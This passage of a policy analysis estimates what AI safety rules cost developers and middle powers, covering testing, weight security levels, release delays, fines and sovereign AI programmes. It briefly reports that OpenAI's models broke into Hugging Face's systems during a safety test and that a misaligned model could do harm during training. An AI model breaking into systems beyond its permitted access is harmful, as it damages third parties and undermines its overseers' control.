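Making the tests can cost more than running them. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a customer wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would attack serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) also reports that one frontier developer dismissed the problem and suggested using its own model to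 find new flaws.

A test with twenty purchased flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. Developers could split that cost if they all used the same test, which is one reason for governments to share testing. A developer that commissioned the test alone would pay more for it than for all the other evaluations described here.

### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying for its development and can strip out its safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which makes them attractive to attackers ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states. It found no confirmed public case of theft up to December 2025, but it also found that security varies widely between companies and may be too weak to stop sophisticated attackers.

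The usual scale for this protection comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises its five security levels by the attackers that each can probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
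- SL4: most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, such as national intelligence services.
- SL5: most of those institutions' top-priority operations.

Thiergart (2025), a leader of the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, estimated in the talk *Security* that most frontier developers were completing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A 2026 blog post, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3. Both estimates are informal because companies do not publish their levels. SL3 is a reasonable assumption for a new developer, which would want protection from criminals and dishonest employees but would probably not be the first target of a foreign intelligence service.

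#### The price of SL3

The best public indication of the cost is in an older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. The standard covers attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies and insiders, but not by states that target the company specifically. This range of attackers is close to SL3's, although the two scales are different.

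*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 3,500 staff in late 2025, with an average salary of $310,000 plus about 40 per cent in benefits. If OpenAI followed Anthropic's rule, it would need 175 to 350 security staff, who would cost $76 million to $152 million a year, not counting any shares in the company. A developer with 300 employees at 150,000 euros each would need 15 to 30 security staff, who would cost 2.3 million to 4.5 million euros a year. Even 2.3 million euros is more than The Future Society's total for the largest model it considered.

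Not all of this security spending is due to the law, since companies would protect their expensive models anyway. Developers that publish their weights have less to protect, although they still need to secure their next model during training.

#### The price of SL5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe the highest level of security, which is meant to withstand an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. The developer would have to cut its network off from the outside world, keep the weights in shielded racks inside specially built facilities and vet its staff at five levels of sensitivity. Two people would have to approve critical operations on the models. Companies would have to plan much of this, including the buildings and hardware, years ahead because they could not add it at short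 notice.

Nevo estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would take "tens of billions" in funding, with the US government as owner. Even $10 billion would be several thousand times The Future Society's highest total. Thiergart also warned that the strict separation of information common in American security programmes would cause prohibitive productivity losses at AI companies.

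RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a smaller version, SL5 data centers that only run finished models, and concludes that companies could build them today with proven technology. Operators would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends these data centers mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

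Security specialists currently set SL5 as a goal for the leading American companies, and a middle power's first developer would not normally have to meet it. If a government did require it, security would cost far more than any other part of compliance. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to raise security at American developers and concludes that mandatory government standards would protect the most and cost the most, and that overly strict ones could keep small firms out.

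New entrants do have one advantage, because a country planning its first large AI data centre can still build security in from the start. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that this is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

### Delay

In June 2026, as the US government began to control who could use some new American models, the policy analyst Dean W. Ball argued that developers recover much of a frontier model's enormous training cost in the few months after its release (quoted in Willison 2026). Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, so he argued that every week of delay cuts into a short earning period. This argument applies to any rule that delays a release. Ball also argued that companies had planned their data centres on the assumption of worldwide sales, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve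 a hundred government-approved customers.

The figures for GPT-5 support the idea of a short earning period. It was OpenAI's leading model for about four months, from August to December 2025. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that in that time the company took in about $6 billion and spent $4 billion on computing to serve its users. That left about $2 billion, compared with about $5 billion of research and development in the four months before release. A Google model had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months.

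Spread over the four months, $2 billion is about $16 million a day, or $110 million for each week of delay. The loss could be no higher than this, for reasons that answer much of Ball's argument.

The $6 billion overstates the cost of a delay, mainly because a company keeps earning while it waits. The figure includes everything OpenAI sold during those months, such as older models and ChatGPT subscriptions. A late release loses the company only the revenue from customers who leave, or never join, because the new model is missing. Nobody outside the company can measure that loss well.

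A delay also does less damage if competitors face the same one. If every developer selling in Europe had to wait two weeks, each model would reach the market two weeks later and lose its lead two weeks later, so its earning period would move without getting much shorter. If only French developers had to wait, Mistral's earning period would shrink. This is an argument for basing duties on where a model is sold, as the EU does, although a company can still release its model elsewhere first.

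Developers can also test while they train. Anthropic's older policy tied full testing to growth in a model's abilities rather than to its release date, and aimed to finish the tests and the resulting decision in about a month. Some evaluators want earlier testing for safety reasons. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. Early testing would shorten the wait before release, though developers would still have to check the final version.

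Sevilla and colleagues also doubt that GPT-5 is typical. They expect models to stay relevant for longer, partly because businesses that buy AI are becoming less likely to switch. If a model earns revenue for a year instead of four months, a two-week delay takes up 4 per cent of that time instead of 12 per cent.

Ball's argument still has force for a company without savings. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the filing for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could therefore survive a long delay, but a start-up with six months of cash might not. However, a start-up some months behind the frontier would not lose the most profitable weeks to a delay, because better models are already on sale when its own arrives. Its customers are more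 likely to be paying for a low price, local support or control over their data, and they will probably still want those things after a two-week delay.

The delays may be short now because testing is rushed. Axios reported that some outside testers had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, and that several often had to share one connection with a usage limit. A rule guaranteeing testers several weeks would probably produce better evidence, but it would also add delay that today's figures don't include.

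Permits and power connections can cause far more expensive delays than safety rules do. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, or about $1.4 million per day of delay. A government that wants to save its developers time should look at its electricity grid as well as its safety rules.

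#### Chips for safety research

Some proposals would go beyond testing and make developers reserve part of their computing power for safety research. This would create a different kind of cost, though none of the laws described in the previous section requires it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a frontier developer that uses 50 per cent of its chips for research on stronger models, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers. At full speed, the developer's push towards far more capable AI takes 18 months.

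Suppose a regulator doubled the safety share to 10 per cent. If the developer took the extra chips from those serving customers, its research on stronger models would finish on time, but customers would lose a ninth of the computing that serves them. If it took the chips from that research, the research would slow down. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the computing behind it, and that a developer's total computing doubles every six months. On those assumptions, Gan's formula gives a delay of about 18 days at the end of the 18 months.

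Gan finds that it is cheaper to take the extra safety computing from customers if the developer can use the chips freed at the end of the research to serve customers immediately, because finishing on time is then valuable. If those chips would sit idle, slowing the research is cheaper.

### Legal exposure

The Future Society also left out the cost of enforcement action, of which fines are the easiest part to estimate. If a small developer had a 2 per cent chance each year of paying the EU's maximum fine of 15 million euros, its expected loss would be 300,000 euros a year. For a company with revenue of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine is 600 million euros, so the expected loss at the same odds is 12 million. The 2 per cent is a guess, since the Commission has had the power to fine these companies for only a few months.

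An order that stops sales could cost more than a fine. The American export-control order that affected Anthropic in June 2026 drew investors' attention to this risk, and the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that there was definitely regulatory risk. A company can estimate the loss from such an order, or from a withdrawal by the EU's AI Office, as it would for a late release, by multiplying the days off the market by the daily earnings it would lose.

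Testing also carries legal risk. According to Axios, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test in July 2026. Developers therefore need a secure place to test for hacking skills, and its cost belongs in the budget for both testing and security.

A developer that spends less on preventing accidents may face some of the same costs after one. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* said safety failures could hurt investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. Several of these are also costs of compliance.

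### Putting the costs together

An adviser can combine the main costs in one formula:

cost = staff and documents + testing + security + (days of delay × daily earnings forgone)

Daily earnings forgone are smaller than daily revenue. A reasonable estimate is annual revenue divided by 365, multiplied by the gross margin (the share of revenue left after paying for the computing that serves customers) and by the share of earnings that depends on the new model.

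The example below uses two imaginary companies, one with 300 employees and 200 million euros of revenue, the other with 4,000 employees and 20 billion euros. All the inputs are invented, though some are close to the figures above. The gross margin is 30 per cent, which is what Sevilla and colleagues estimated for OpenAI, and 5 per cent of employees work on security. The example also assumes a two-week delay and that half of each company's earnings depend on the new model. As in the earlier example, one euro equals one dollar.

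| Cost in one year | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and documents | €1.5 million (8 people at €150,000, plus legal advice) | €20 million (40 people at €400,000, plus legal advice) |
| Testing | €1 million | €10 million |
| Security | €3 million (15 people, plus equipment) | €100 million (200 people, plus equipment) |
| Delay of 14 days | €1.15 million (€82,000 a day) | €115 million (€8.2 million a day) |
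| Total | €6.65 million | €245 million |
| Share of revenue | 3.3% | 1.2% |

Security is the largest cost for the small developer, at 45 per cent of the total. For the large developer, delay costs slightly more than security. Testing costs both developers the least, though it gets much of the public attention.

The two-week delay costs each company about 0.6 per cent of its revenue, because the loss is proportional to sales. The other costs are not proportional to sales, and would come to about 2.8 per cent of revenue for the small developer and about 0.7 per cent for the large one. Rules that mainly require documents, tests and security therefore favour large companies more than rules that mainly cause delay do.

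The result depends heavily on the length of the delay. Delay becomes the biggest cost after 12 days for the large developer and after 37 days for the small one. A 90-day delay would raise the small developer's total cost to 12.9 million euros, or 6.5 per cent of revenue, and the large developer's to 870 million, or 4.3 per cent. This may be why large American companies worry so much about the timing of government reviews.

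The law causes only part of the spending in these totals. Suppose the small developer would have spent 2 million euros on security and half a million on testing anyway, to protect its investment and satisfy its customers. Its safety duties would then add 4.15 million euros, or 2.1 per cent of revenue. An adviser can estimate this added cost better by asking the company how many security staff it already has and how many of its tests it would run without the law. For a large foreign supplier, it is more useful to ask how many days its last release waited for a review that it could not have finished during training.

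## Whether compliance or capital is the main obstacle

The small developer in the last example spent 3.3 per cent of its revenue on safety compliance. To find out whether costs like that keep a country out of frontier AI, an adviser can list everything a frontier developer needs, quantify each item, and ask which would still stop the country if compliance cost nothing. An obstacle is binding if removing it alone would bring the country closer to having a frontier developer.

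### What a frontier developer needs in 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five American developers were using at the end of 2025. It measures capacity in H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and counts each newer chip as several H100s. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 615,000. These figures are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Ownership is even more concentrated, since five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI.

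A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, including servers, and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. With the up-front cost spread over the life of the equipment, the total is about $8.5 million per megawatt per year. The small developer's entire compliance bill of 6.65 million euros would pay for less than one megawatt for a year.

OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

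Waiting years for a grid connection is a bigger problem for European data centres than the price of electricity. European industry pays roughly twice the American price. At the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour assumed in Epoch AI's data-centre model, a one-gigawatt site spends about $0.6 billion a year on electricity. Doubling the price adds another $0.6 billion to an annual cost of $8.5 billion, or 7 per cent.

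Based on staffing estimates by Sevilla and colleagues, OpenAI's payroll in late 2025 was about $1.5 billion a year, not counting shares. Middle powers train good researchers but often lose them. Chatham House gives the example of DeepMind, which Google bought for around $500 million in 2014. A steady stream of British AI researchers then left for the United States.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion for the year. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

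A company that trails the leaders by a few months seems to lose most of the market. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Sacra's investment research report *$100B sovereign AI boom* puts Mistral's at $400 million in January. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

The table compares these figures with what middle powers have or plan.

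| Need | Leading American developers | Middle powers | Still an obstacle if compliance were free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.6 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents each | 4,000 newer chips for Mistral's latest model | Yes |
| Data centres | $38 billion per gigawatt | EU target of four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Yes, because of the cost |
| Power | 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI at the end of 2025 | Available in several countries, often after a long wait | Partly |
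| Researchers | Payroll of about $1.5 billion at OpenAI | Strong universities, weak retention | Yes |
| Money | $40 billion to $50 billion a year on computing | $16 billion for all of South Korea's AI, chip and data-centre plans in 2027 | Yes |
| Customers | $30 billion in annualised revenue at Anthropic by the end of March | $400 million at Mistral in January | Yes |

### What remains when compliance is free

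Most of the obstacles in the table are financial. A middle power can usually buy AI chips (GPUs) if it can pay for them, although the United States can attach conditions to the sale. The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026) reports that Nvidia still plans to supply South Korea with up to 260,000 GPUs. If they are all Nvidia's Blackwell models, they are equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, slightly more than SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. But no single Korean developer will have them all, and a frontier developer needs that many for itself.

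American companies raise this kind of money because investors expect them to win customers. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI, and investors covered the difference. In May 2026 they invested another $65 billion in the company. Brookings cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that middle powers' capital markets are too shallow for this, so governments would have to bear most of the cost. He guesses that a joint frontier project would cost $500 billion over four years.

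The capital required also keeps rising. Suppose a government spends a tenth as much on computing as a leading developer and then holds its spending steady. If the developer triples its budget each year, the government will be spending about 3 per cent as much after one year and 1 per cent after two.

Money alone is not enough, though. Meta and SpaceXAI have more chips than any middle-power developer and work under American law, yet neither had a model among the five top scorers Willison listed in October. SpaceXAI now rents out much of its capacity to Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year. Leicht takes this as a sign that even rich companies see no business case for coming second.

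The pattern of regulation also suggests that compliance is not what stops middle powers from building frontier AI. Britain and Japan impose almost no binding safety duties on model developers, and neither has a frontier developer of its own. The EU has the strictest duties of any middle power and is home to Mistral. The comparison is imperfect because a British developer that sells in the EU must also follow EU rules, but middle powers were far behind before those rules took effect in August 2025.

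A more optimistic view is that countries can acquire advantages they do not start with. Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* cites POSCO, the South Korean steelmaker, which the World Bank called the world's most efficient producer in 1981 after a doubtful beginning. So a state can build an industry that experts would have advised against. But steelmaking changed slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up using known technology. In AI, the cost of the final training run for a leading model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year, according to a 2024 study by Epoch AI.

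Catching up with last year's models is much easier than reaching the frontier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI programmes, reports that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. It concludes that a determined state can always build last year's model, but that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability.

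### What the sovereign programmes have produced

#### Canada

On 29 October 2026, the Canadian government committed to buying a stake of up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in Cohere, alongside private investors including Nvidia, the telecoms company Bell and the German retailer Schwarz Group. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the government will pay in stages as Cohere meets its commitments. Cohere has to create at least 1,000 technical jobs, keep its headquarters in Canada, spend at least 1.7 billion Canadian dollars on computing there by 2030, and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

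At about 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, the full stake is worth roughly $1.15 billion, or what Anthropic spent on computing in 11 days last quarter. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of construction costs, the computing commitment, worth about $1.2 billion, would pay for a 32-megawatt site with about 15,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 39,000 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 45 times as many H100s at the end of 2025.

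Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha still needs regulators' approval, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026). The merger would combine two teams and the goodwill of two governments, but neither company has trained a model close to the frontier.

#### France

Mistral has come closest to the frontier with private money. It trained its Large 4 model on 4,000 Blackwell chips for two months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) implies that each chip needs about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so the 4,000 chips need about 8.4 megawatts. At $8.5 million per megawatt per year, the run cost about $12 million. The true figure may be higher, because a small European site probably costs more to run than the large American one in Epoch AI's model.

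The final run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Before it, a developer runs experiments, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on computing for research with estimates of what their final runs cost. The final runs took up 9.6 per cent of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. (Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed on the stock exchange.)

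Applying the highest and lowest of these shares to Mistral puts research computing for Large 4 at about $50 million to $120 million. A company with $400 million in annualised revenue can afford that. The headline cost of a training run leaves out this spending, so it is a poor guide to what a country would have to spend.

#### South Korea

South Korea has run the most systematic experiment. In 2025 the government started a competition to build a national model, originally aiming for about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. Five teams started. The ministry eliminated two in January 2026, later added one, and cut the field from four to three in August, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. According to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*, a report of the ministry's briefing, each team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second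 half of the year, which would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent.

If a team used all its chips for a single six-month run, at 40 per cent of their rated speed, it would reach about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. That is just above the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about a thirtieth of the largest known training run, SpaceXAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10^26.

Motif Technologies, a start-up, was eliminated from the competition even though its model scored highest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It scored 47, ahead of Upstage with 37, SK Telecom with 35 and LG with 31, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). The ministry said that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (Lee, 2026) reports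 that Motif lost on usability and practical application, because experts and users controlled 60 of the 100 points. Motif has filed an objection.

By late October, the top score on Artificial Analysis's list was 58. If the index did not change in the meantime, Motif was 11 points behind and the three remaining teams were 21 to 27 points behind. After Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April, the government accepted that the original target had become harder to reach. It is now planning a separate frontier project, discussed at the end of this section.

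#### The UAE, Japan, India and Switzerland

The United Arab Emirates could pay for a frontier training run, but none of its models, including the open-weight Falcon series, is at the frontier. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it plans a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. To get American chips, it had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Its remaining obstacles are probably a shortage of experienced researchers and these American conditions.

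Japan and the UAE account for over two-thirds of disclosed sovereign AI investment by governments and companies, according to an index that *Sovereign by necessity?* cites from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Japan is funding selected domestic models in case it loses access to foreign ones. India has a $1.25 billion strategy and supports models such as Sarvam, which is trained on Indian languages for use in health and education. Neither Japan nor India is trying to match frontier models. If South Korea's ministry was right about Motif 3, no model from Japan, India or the UAE scored above 47 in August.

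Switzerland built its model in the public sector. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb for training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

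6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations

That is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

A government that only wants a useful national model can spend much less than any of these programmes. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, estimates that training one on H100s would cost $8 million to $14 million.

### Where compliance still matters

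Compliance still matters to companies such as Mistral. The small developer in the previous section spent about 4.15 million euros a year on duties it would not have met without the law. If Mistral had the same costs and developed one model like Large 4 each year, compliance would cost roughly 3 to 8 per cent as much as its research computing, enough for a company trying to keep up with better-funded rivals to notice. There are three common arguments that the effect is larger than these percentages suggest.

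**Compliance takes up a larger share of a small company's staff.** The eight compliance staff in the earlier example would be under 3 per cent of a company with 300 employees but 13 per cent of one with 60. Motif showed that a small team can build a strong model, so this concern applies to some of the most promising developers. But some compliance work may help a company win support. South Korea's ministry said that LG's model was highly rated for reliability and risk management, and LG advanced despite having the lowest benchmark score of the four teams.

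Investors dislike legal uncertainty, but it has not stopped the largest deals. Anthropic had already signed the EU's Code of Practice when it raised $65 billion. Cohere has signed it too, and its new investors committed their money almost three months after the Commission gained the power to issue fines. The merged company also plans to have one of its two headquarters in Berlin, inside the EU. This evidence is incomplete because it cannot include investors who stayed away. Canada's government also has reasons to invest that a pension fund would not share.

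A follower loses customers when it delays a release. The previous section estimated that a two-week delay would cost a small developer about 0.6 per cent of its annual revenue. Mistral does not seem to expect a much larger loss, since it launched Large 4, which is above the EU's compute threshold, two months after enforcement began.

In July 2025, however, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European business leaders in an open letter asking the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. Mistral signed the Code of Practice the same month. The company evidently thought the rules were costly enough to lobby against, but not to give up the European market or to refuse the Code as Meta did.

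*Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that when South Korea's ministry asked competing companies what they would need to compete at the frontier, they said the country would have to pool its resources. This is weak evidence about compliance, because companies have an obvious interest in asking for public money. But they could also have asked for looser rules, and the ministry did not report that they did.

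### South Korea's frontier project, worked through

The new project is due to start in March 2027. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, possibly through a new company that the country's main developers would join. Nam reports that 3.9 trillion won of this would pay for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and the other 800 billion for training data. Participating companies must match the investment, so the total could reach about $7 billion.

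At that price, each chip costs about $290,000. In Epoch AI's data-centre model, a Blackwell chip costs about $80,000, including its share of the building and equipment. Vera Rubin chips are newer and faster, but the Korean figure probably also covers several years of hosting and electricity.

The chips would be enough for a large training run. 최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*, a report on a separate state purchase, gives the speed of a Vera Rubin chip as 3.5 × 10^16 operations per second. Assuming that this is for 4-bit arithmetic and that the speed halves at 8 bits, each chip equals about nine H100s and the project would have about 88,000. Three months of training at 30 per cent of the rated speed would give:

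10,000 × (1.75 × 10^16) × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) × 0.3 ≈ 4 × 10^26 operations

That is close to the compute used to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. It is also above 10^26, so South Korea would no longer count as a middle power under Schwab and colleagues' test. The model could still be well behind the frontier. Training compute for leading models has grown four to five times a year, and if that continued, the largest runs in mid-2027 would use 20 to 30 times as much compute as South Korea's.

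The run would also bring more safety duties. It would meet the compute test in South Korea's own law, and it would meet the thresholds in the EU, California and New York if the developer sold the model in those places. Suppose the project spends 5.5 million euros a year on staff, testing and security, the same as the small developer in the earlier example, and has no sales to lose from a delay. The table shows three years of spending, again counting one euro as one dollar.

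| Item | Amount | Share of the government's investment |
|---|---|---|
| Government investment | $3.5 billion | 100% |
| Total with full private matching | $7 billion | 200% |
| Safety compliance for three years | $16.5 million | 0.5% |
| The same at five times the cost | $83 million | 2.4% |
| Research computing at a leading developer for three years | $60 billion to $75 billion | about 1,700% to 2,100% |

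The last row assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend half of their 2026 computing budgets on research, roughly OpenAI's split in 2025. It also assumes no further growth, so the figure is probably far too low. Even so, the whole project with private matching would cover only about a tenth of it.

If South Korea and every foreign market abolished their safety duties, the project could use the savings to add about 57 chips to its 10,000. If compliance cost five times as much, the savings could buy about 285. But meeting a requirement for SL5 security could cost more than the entire project.

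The South Korean ministry says it wants a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-source models, which is a more modest aim than matching OpenAI. The budget may well be enough for that. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a recent year and Z.ai spent $216 million, although both could learn from developers ahead of them, and the best Chinese models have improved since.

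The timetable is a greater worry for a project like this than money or compliance. The government is responding to a model that Anthropic previewed in April 2026, but the project will not start until 11 months after that preview. The existing competition may also be delayed. Nam reported on 5 October that the ministry would choose two finalists by the end of the year, but six days later Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, gave the date as February. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, told Lee that the government should first say what the new model is for and how long it will take, because the frontier will be different next year.

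## Whether strict rules push development into fewer countries

Safety compliance would cost about half a per cent of the South Korean government's planned investment, too little to decide whether its frontier project goes ahead. But a rule can also affect where companies develop models in ways that don't appear in a budget. Investors may avoid a company that has to comply, or the company may leave the country. The table lists four ways a rule could leave fewer countries with frontier developers, and the evidence an adviser should look for.

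| How a rule could do this | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Its fixed cost keeps new firms out | Fewer companies start training large models, or companies stop just below the rule's threshold |
| A developer moves | Companies shift their headquarters or training to places that the rule does not reach |
| A developer withdraws a product | Companies release models late or not at all where the rule applies |
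| The rule limits who may have chips or models | Governments cap or refuse exports, and planned data centres shrink or go elsewhere |

### The gap before the rules

American and Chinese companies built most of the leading models before any of these rules applied. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, US companies produced 40 large foundation models (an older name for general-purpose models) in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and EU companies three. The article argues that the EU AI Act seems designed to widen this gap. The Act's duties for these models began only in August 2025, so complying with them cannot explain the 2024 figures. An issue of The EU AI Act Newsletter makes the same point about the EU's lag in general.

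The best reason to suspect that the EU AI Act helped concentrate development in fewer countries is that companies and investors can react to a law before it applies. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no duties for general-purpose models. National governments and the European Parliament added them in 2022 and 2023. By then, Google had owned DeepMind for eight years and OpenAI had released GPT-3. Expectations about the Act could have influenced later investment, but they did not create the American lead.

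Mistral's founding also counts against a large effect. Its founders started the company in Paris in April 2023, two months before the European Parliament voted for strict duties on models like theirs. But one company can't rule out a small effect.

### The dispute of 2023

The clearest prediction that safety rules would keep European companies out of the market came during the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. In October 2023, negotiators were moving towards a tiered system, with the heaviest duties on the most powerful foundation models. On 10 November, officials from France, Germany and Italy told the other governments that they opposed any binding duties on foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives walked out of the meeting.

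The three governments proposed an alternative in a joint paper a few days later. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing what their models could do and how they had tested them. There would be no penalties at first, though the EU could add them later if companies repeatedly broke the codes. The governments argued that the danger lay in how people used AI, so the law should regulate uses rather than the technology.

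France and Germany each had a company in mind. France's was Mistral, then seven months old. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, lobbied against the EU AI Act's duties on AI models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should regulate products and not the models underlying them. Germany's hope was Aleph Alpha, which had just announced more than $500 million in funding from backers including Bosch and the owner of Lidl.

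The Parliament refused to drop the duties, with support from many AI researchers and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies. The alliance's members mostly build on other companies' models, and they expected to inherit the legal burden if the developers of those models had none. This is a good argument, because a small company that buys a model can't easily test it for dangerous abilities or change how it behaves.

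The deal negotiators reached on 8 December set binding duties for all general-purpose models, with more for those above 10^25 FLOP. France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding duties, but they got part of what they wanted because companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Mistral's models at the time also fell below the threshold, so they avoided the extra duties. President Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it would no longer produce, but all 27 governments approved the text in February 2024.

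#### What the two companies did next

Mistral announced a funding round of 385 million euros within days of the deal. In February 2024 it partnered with Microsoft, which annoyed some members of the Parliament, who had heard for months that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from American companies. Mistral raised another 600 million euros that June. In September 2025, a month after the duties began to apply, it raised 1.7 billion euros in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

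Mistral did not stay below the threshold either. Epoch AI later estimated that training Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral signed the Code of Practice a year after the release.

In September 2024, Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build large general-purpose models and turned to selling software that helps companies and public bodies use AI, including models made by others. Its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was no longer enough to sustain a business. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were still 11 months away, and competitors with far more money were giving comparable models away. Aleph Alpha has since signed the EU's Code of Practice for these models and agreed to merge with Cohere.

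Mistral warned most loudly about the Act but still grew, while the other company changed course for commercial reasons. This doesn't show that the Act's duties were harmless. Mistral might have grown faster without them, and this history would leave out any companies that never started because of them.

### Fixed costs and new firms

Economists have looked for those missing companies after an earlier EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers for EU visitors.

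Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. Concentration was measured with a standard index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, which gives large suppliers extra weight. Facebook and Google gained the most. By the end of 2018, the overall fall in supplier use and the rise in concentration had disappeared, but the effect lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

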